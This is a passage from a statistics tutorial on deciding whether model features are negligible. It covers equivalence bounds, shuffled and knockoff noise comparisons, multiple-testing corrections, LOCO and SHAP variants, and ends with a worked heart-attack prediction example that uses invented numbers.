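The third row is typical of large datasets. Patra and Jha describe two trials of a reading app, in which gains below 0.2 standard deviations would not justify the cost. A gain of 0.30 with 100 pupils per group has the same p-value, 0.034, as a gain of 0.03 with 10,000 per group, but only the second trial shows that the gain is too small to matter.

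An interval more than 2d wide cannot fit inside the band from −d to d. Even if the true effect is exactly zero, d must be about 3.2 standard errors for a 95% interval to fit 80% of the time. Halving d therefore requires about four times as much data.

Hait proves that no choice of test can remove this limit. Suppose the analyst only has to tell effects of at most 0.5d from effects of at least 1.5d. The worst-case error rates for the two groups sum to 1 if the analyst ignores the data. In large samples, the sum for any procedure is at least 0.62 when d equals one standard error and at least 0.05 when d equals four. The theorem covers well-behaved models with one parameter, so it is only a guide for neural networks.

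A Bayesian analyst can instead calculate how much of the posterior lies between −d and d. In the earlier example, the posterior for a gradient had mean 0.10 and standard deviation 0.08, so the zero-interval rule would discard the feature. But with d = 0.1, about half of the posterior lies outside that range, where effects are large enough to matter.

Some AI researchers already report null results this way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, gives an interval of −0.334 to 0.139 standard deviations for one effect and concludes only that the effect is smaller than 0.4. Even that conclusion has a caveat, because the 195 measurements came from 75 prompts. If repeat measurements from the same prompt added no information, the smallest effect the design could reliably detect would rise from 0.335 to about 0.54. Attributions pose the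 same problem, since scores for 1,000 patients from one trained network are not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence about what another network would learn.

### Choosing the smallest effect that matters

When the output has a unit, so does the gradient, and an analyst can calculate d from the smallest change in the prediction that matters. Suppose the smallest change in predicted risk that would alter treatment is one percentage point, and blood pressure realistically varies by 20 points. Then d is 0.01/20, or 0.0005 per point. Input times gradient and binned LIME coefficients are already in units of the output, so for them d can be the percentage point itself. With input times gradient, however, a feature close to its baseline will score near zero and pass whatever its slope.

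Choosing d is harder when the output is an arbitrary internal score, or when software rescales the attributions to add up to 1. With 1,000 features, the average rescaled attribution is 0.001, so a fixed d of 0.01 would make almost every feature negligible.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, sets the bounds in standardised units, such as standard deviations. *Equivalence testing for linear regression* (2020) warns that an analyst cannot simply put a standardised bound into the usual procedure, because the standard deviation used for scaling is itself an estimate and the test has to allow for its error.

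Researchers without a practical threshold have used substitutes. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* uses the conventional value for a small effect, 0.10. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a replication of a brain-stimulation study, uses the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, that is about 1.5 times the original study's standard error. These choices make a claim checkable, but neither shows that smaller effects are unimportant. A threshold based on a change in the prediction is better justified.

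Tomek and colleagues accept that people will choose different bounds and ask them to state and justify their choice. The analyst should also fix d before seeing the scores, because with d = 2, even the interval from −1.5 to 1.9 would count as negligible.

### Absolute scores need a noise comparison

Many analysts average absolute scores so that positive and negative values don't cancel. Like squaring, this makes the zero-interval rule unreliable. If a useless feature's scores are standard normal noise, the central 95% of their absolute values runs from about 0.03 to 2.24. This interval excludes zero, as does the interval for every other noise feature, so the rule keeps them all. More scores do not help, because the average absolute value converges to about 0.80.

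The analyst can find out what score a useless feature would get by shuffling the feature's values among the rows, retraining the model and computing the score again. Doing this 19 times gives 19 scores to rank alongside the real one. If the feature is independent of both the target and the other features, its real score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places, so it will come first only 5% of the time. Retraining is necessary because shuffling only the inputs being explained would leave some scores unchanged, such as a linear model's gradients.

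An analyst can also add artificial noise features, but these must resemble the real ones. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) discusses a known bias of tree models towards features with many distinct values, which offer more places to split. A useless feature with 20 categories could therefore easily score higher than a noise feature generated by coin flips. Shuffling a real feature preserves its values but destroys its correlations with the other features. A suppressor or a redundant feature can therefore score higher than its shuffled copies. A higher score shows that the model learned to use the feature, but another feature may have served equally well.

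### Testing many features

Of 100 useless features, about five will have 95% intervals that exclude zero, even if every interval has the right coverage. If ten of 1,000 features are informative, a rule that keeps features whose intervals exclude zero would keep about 50 useless ones, so at least 83% of the features it kept would be useless.

The Bonferroni correction for 100 features uses 99.95% intervals, which extend 3.48 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of useless features among those selected. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kq/m, and selects the features with the k smallest p-values. Patra and Jha note that this keeps the false discovery rate at or below q when the tests are independent or positively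 related.

These corrections protect against keeping useless features, but they also make it harder to exclude zero, so the zero-interval rule discards more features that have real effects. Claims that features are negligible need a separate correction. If 100 features all had effects exactly equal to d, equivalence tests at the 5% level would wrongly classify about five of them as negligible.

### Removing a feature and retraining

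Leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, tests whether a feature helps predict the target. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) introduced it. The analyst trains one model with all the features and another without feature j, then compares their losses on the same held-out cases:

LOCOⱼ = average of (loss without feature j − loss with all features)

The result is in units of prediction error, which makes it easier to choose a threshold. An analyst who wants to drop the feature needs the upper end of the interval to be below the smallest increase in error that matters.

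A LOCO of zero means that the best model of the chosen type predicts equally well without the feature. According to *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024), if the models with and without the feature are both the best possible under squared error or cross-entropy, a nonzero LOCO proves that the feature is conditionally informative. With cross-entropy, which scores the whole predicted distribution, a LOCO of zero also proves that the feature is conditionally uninformative. With squared error it doesn't, because LOCO is also zero for a feature that changes only the spread of the target and leaves the best single prediction the same.

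*Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency* (2025) gives a normal approximation for testing whether LOCO is zero. Such approximations, like the earlier coverage theorem, can fail at exactly zero. In this case, the failure occurs because the two models' losses become almost identical. Evaluating the models on separate held-out samples avoids this but widens the interval.

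LOCO fails on redundant features if the analyst acts on several results at once. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) notes that two perfectly correlated features both get zero importance, however well they predict. The direct remedy is to remove the whole group of correlated features and retrain. In the earlier regression with a correlation of 0.99, removing either feature alone hardly changes the error variance, but removing both raises it by 1.

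Retraining the model for every feature takes a lot of computation. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) describes a method that needs less because it keeps the original model and shuffles the feature conditionally, which preserves the feature's relationship to the other features but removes its own link to the target. A redundant feature scores low if the other features nearly determine its values, because shuffling then barely changes them.

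### Knockoffs

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that serves as a more realistic noise comparison than a shuffled column. *Panning for Gold* (2016) introduced model-X knockoffs, a version that works with almost any model. The analyst generates a knockoff for every feature without looking at the target. Swapping any features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged, so the knockoffs have the same correlations as the originals.

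The analyst then trains a model on both sets and calculates

Wⱼ = |score of feature j| − |score of its knockoff|

If feature j is conditionally uninformative, Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive values are false. The method selects every feature with Wⱼ ≥ t, where t is the smallest positive threshold that satisfies

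(1 + number of W values ≤ −t) / (number of W values ≥ t) ≤ q

This keeps the false discovery rate at or below q at any sample size, provided the analyst knows the distribution of the features well enough to build valid knockoffs. The model does not have to be correct. The average absolute gradient, input times gradient or LIME coefficient could serve as the score, and the knockoffs would supply the error guarantee that these attributions lack, as long as the calculation treats each feature and its knockoff alike. *Deep-gKnock* (2019) builds a knockoff procedure for deep networks.

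The guarantee applies only to the features that the method selects. A feature it does not select may be uninformative, or the test may have had too little power to detect it. Because of the 1 in the numerator, the method must select at least ten features or none when q = 0.1. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) describes how this drastically reduces power when fewer than 1/q features matter.

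Knockoffs are useless for exact duplicates. If x₁ and x₂ are identical, the knockoff of x₂ must have the same relationship to x₁ as x₂ does, so it must also be identical to x₁, and x₂ cannot score higher than its knockoff. Strong correlation causes a milder version of the problem. Spector and Janson (2020) prove in *Powerful Knockoffs via Minimizing Reconstructability* that a standard way of building knockoffs can have no power even in simple linear models with correlated features, because it lets the model reconstruct a feature's effect from the knockoffs. Their alternative construction makes reconstruction harder and did much better in many of their simulations.

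Instead of testing each feature, group knockoffs test whether a group of correlated features carries information that the other groups do not. *Second-order group knockoffs with applications to GWAS* (2023) tested them on 200 features, ten of which had real effects, with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring features. Group knockoffs found many more of the real effects than ordinary knockoffs did, but selecting a group does not show which of its features matter.

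### Ten mechanisms with known answers

Raskutti and colleagues compared LOCO, knockoffs and other methods on ten simulated mechanisms. Each had 18 features, of which six had a designed role and 12 were independent noise. They generated seven datasets at each of three sample sizes, 50, 500 and 5,000, and measured how much of each method's total score went to features that were uninformative in a given sense. These four mechanisms separate the senses most clearly:

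| Mechanism | How the target depends on the features | Features labelled uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | On whether the two features in each pair have the same sign | All six, marginally |
| Dependent features | On one feature in each pair, while the other is a noisy copy | The copies, conditionally and functionally |
| Redundant pairs | On the average of two nearly identical features | One of each pair, conditionally |
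| Changing spread | One feature in each pair shifts the mean and the other changes the spread | The spread features, functionally, and for predicting the mean |

Knockoffs did well on the dependent features. They gave the noisy copies scores near zero, even though the copies were highly correlated with the target, and separated them better as the sample grew. On the redundant pairs, they gave some importance to the features labelled as copies, but less than methods that describe the prediction function did.

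LOCO gave low scores to all six features in the redundant pairs, since dropping one member of a pair barely hurt the predictions. The 12 noise features had scores of similar size because of estimation error, so the scores didn't distinguish the paired features from noise. Raskutti and colleagues count this as a failure, but a small score is correct for each feature alone, since the target uses both members of a pair equally and calling either one the "copy" is arbitrary.

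LOCO also missed the features in the parity mechanism and in one based on products. It can detect interactions in principle, but the boosted trees used to estimate the losses had not learned them well enough. If the full model does not capture an interaction, removing one of the features involved does not increase the loss. A LOCO near zero is therefore weak evidence that a feature is uninformative unless the analyst knows that the full model predicts well.

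The simulation did not include gradients, input times gradient or LIME. The closest method it included was integrated gradients, applied to the true function. Integrated gradients detected the nonlinear effects and gave high scores to both features in each redundant pair, as a method that describes the function should.

The same disagreements appeared in data from 461 tumours. Integrated gradients gave high importance to the protein beta-catenin because the predicted tumour type changed sharply with its level. Knockoffs did not detect any information in beta-catenin beyond what the other features provided. Redundancy is a plausible reason, since the typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its most strongly correlated partner.

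### Two proposals for SHAP scores

RoSHAP, which Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) introduced in *RoSHAP*, ranks features by repeated scores without testing whether an interval contains zero. It refits the model on bootstrap samples and adds up a feature's absolute SHAP scores in each refit. The final score is

RoSHAP = (1 − P₀) · m² / s

where P₀ is the share of refits in which the total is exactly zero, m is the median of the nonzero totals and s is the standard deviation of all the totals. A feature ranks high if it contributes often, strongly and consistently.

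Xiang and colleagues tested RoSHAP on 600 samples with ten real features and 990 noise features. With 1,000 refits, eight of the real features ranked in the top 12. The other two ranked 53rd and 85th and had totals of exactly zero in 28% and 37% of refits, so frequent zeros did not mean that a feature was uninformative. A single SHAP run gave the strongest real feature a score of zero. LIME put six real features in the top seven but ranked another 999th out of 1,000. The comparison favours RoSHAP because it used many refits while the other methods used single runs, and it does not show how LIME would do with the same repetition.

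The idea only partly applies to smooth networks. Tree models produce exact zeros when they never split on a feature, but a smooth network's gradients are almost never exactly zero. P₀ would then be zero for every feature, and the rest of the formula has no natural zero point. If a noise feature had independent standard normal gradients at 100 inputs, its absolute total would average about 80 with a standard deviation of 6, and its score would exceed 1,000. The formula could still rank features on a common scale, but an analyst would need shuffled copies to know which scores noise could produce.

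Zhu and colleagues compute an interval for each SHAP score without retraining. They keep a tree's splits fixed and imagine adding a few examples of unknown class to its leaves. If 20 of the 60 examples in a leaf belong to the target class, one extra example could make the proportion anything from 20/61 to 21/61. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest SHAP score that such additions could produce. Its width correlated strongly with the variation between bootstrap refits in random forests (rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.92), but less strongly in single trees (0.36 to 0.57).

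Zhu and colleagues then summarise each interval in two ways. The pessimistic score averages, over inputs, the smallest absolute value in the interval, which is zero if the interval contains zero. The safe score averages the largest absolute value instead. In a test with five informative features among 50, the pessimistic score separated them from the rest with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.82 for ordinary SHAP, 0.81 for the safe score and 0.85 for a method that used data left out of training. Penalising intervals that contain zero therefore helped very little. The researchers caution that calling a feature completely uninformative is often too strong, and they recommend the safe score when removing an informative feature would be a serious mistake.

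The leaf calculation does not apply to gradients, since a tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere. Both summaries work with any signed score that has an interval at each input, including gradients from a Bayesian network. The largest absolute value in the interval is especially useful because, if it is below d, the whole interval lies between −d and d. The analyst has to check this at each input, since the average can be small even when a few effects are large.

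### A worked decision

Suppose a network predicts the log-odds of a heart attack, and the gradient for total cholesterol has a 95% interval from −0.3 to 0.4 per standard deviation. A clinic wants to know whether its next model can do without this measurement. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

The analyst first checks what varied to produce the interval and finds that it is a percentile range over 1,000 patients from one network, so it does not measure uncertainty about the slope. Retraining the network on bootstrap samples gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.06 to 0.10 for the average gradient.

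The clinic wants to know whether cholesterol adds information about heart attacks beyond the other measurements, so "uninformative" here means conditionally uninformative. This is a separate question from whether the existing network uses cholesterol. It clearly does, because its gradient with respect to cholesterol is nonzero for most patients.

The clinic decides that 0.05 per standard deviation is the smallest average slope that matters, since a slope of that size changes the predicted risk by at most about 1.25 percentage points. The 90% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.09, which extends past 0.05, so the result is unresolved. If the estimate stayed at 0.02, the analyst would need about five times as many patients to call the slope negligible.

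A narrower interval for the average slope would still not show that cholesterol is uninformative, because an interaction with another feature could make positive and negative slopes cancel. The average slope is 0.20 in the younger half of the patients and −0.16 in the older half. The average squared gradient is 0.04, compared with 0.002 to 0.006 in 19 retrainings with shuffled cholesterol. The network therefore relies on cholesterol more than it would on noise.

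The analyst also looks for features that are redundant with total cholesterol and finds that LDL cholesterol, one of its components, has a correlation of 0.95 with it. Finally, the analyst retrains the model without total cholesterol, without LDL cholesterol, and without both, using several seeds and data splits. The clinic has decided in advance that a rise of 0.005 in held-out cross-entropy would matter.

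| Removed before retraining | Rise in held-out cross-entropy, 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Total cholesterol | −0.001 to 0.003 |
| LDL cholesterol | 0.000 to 0.004 |
| Both | 0.014 to 0.028 |

The clinic can drop either measurement but not both. Total cholesterol is negligible for prediction when LDL is available. If removing both had given an interval of −0.002 to 0.003, the clinic could have dropped both for this population and this type of model. Even then, a doctor could not conclude that lowering cholesterol is pointless. If cholesterol causes heart attacks by damaging arteries, and the model's inputs include a good measurement of that damage, removing cholesterol would barely affect the model's performance.
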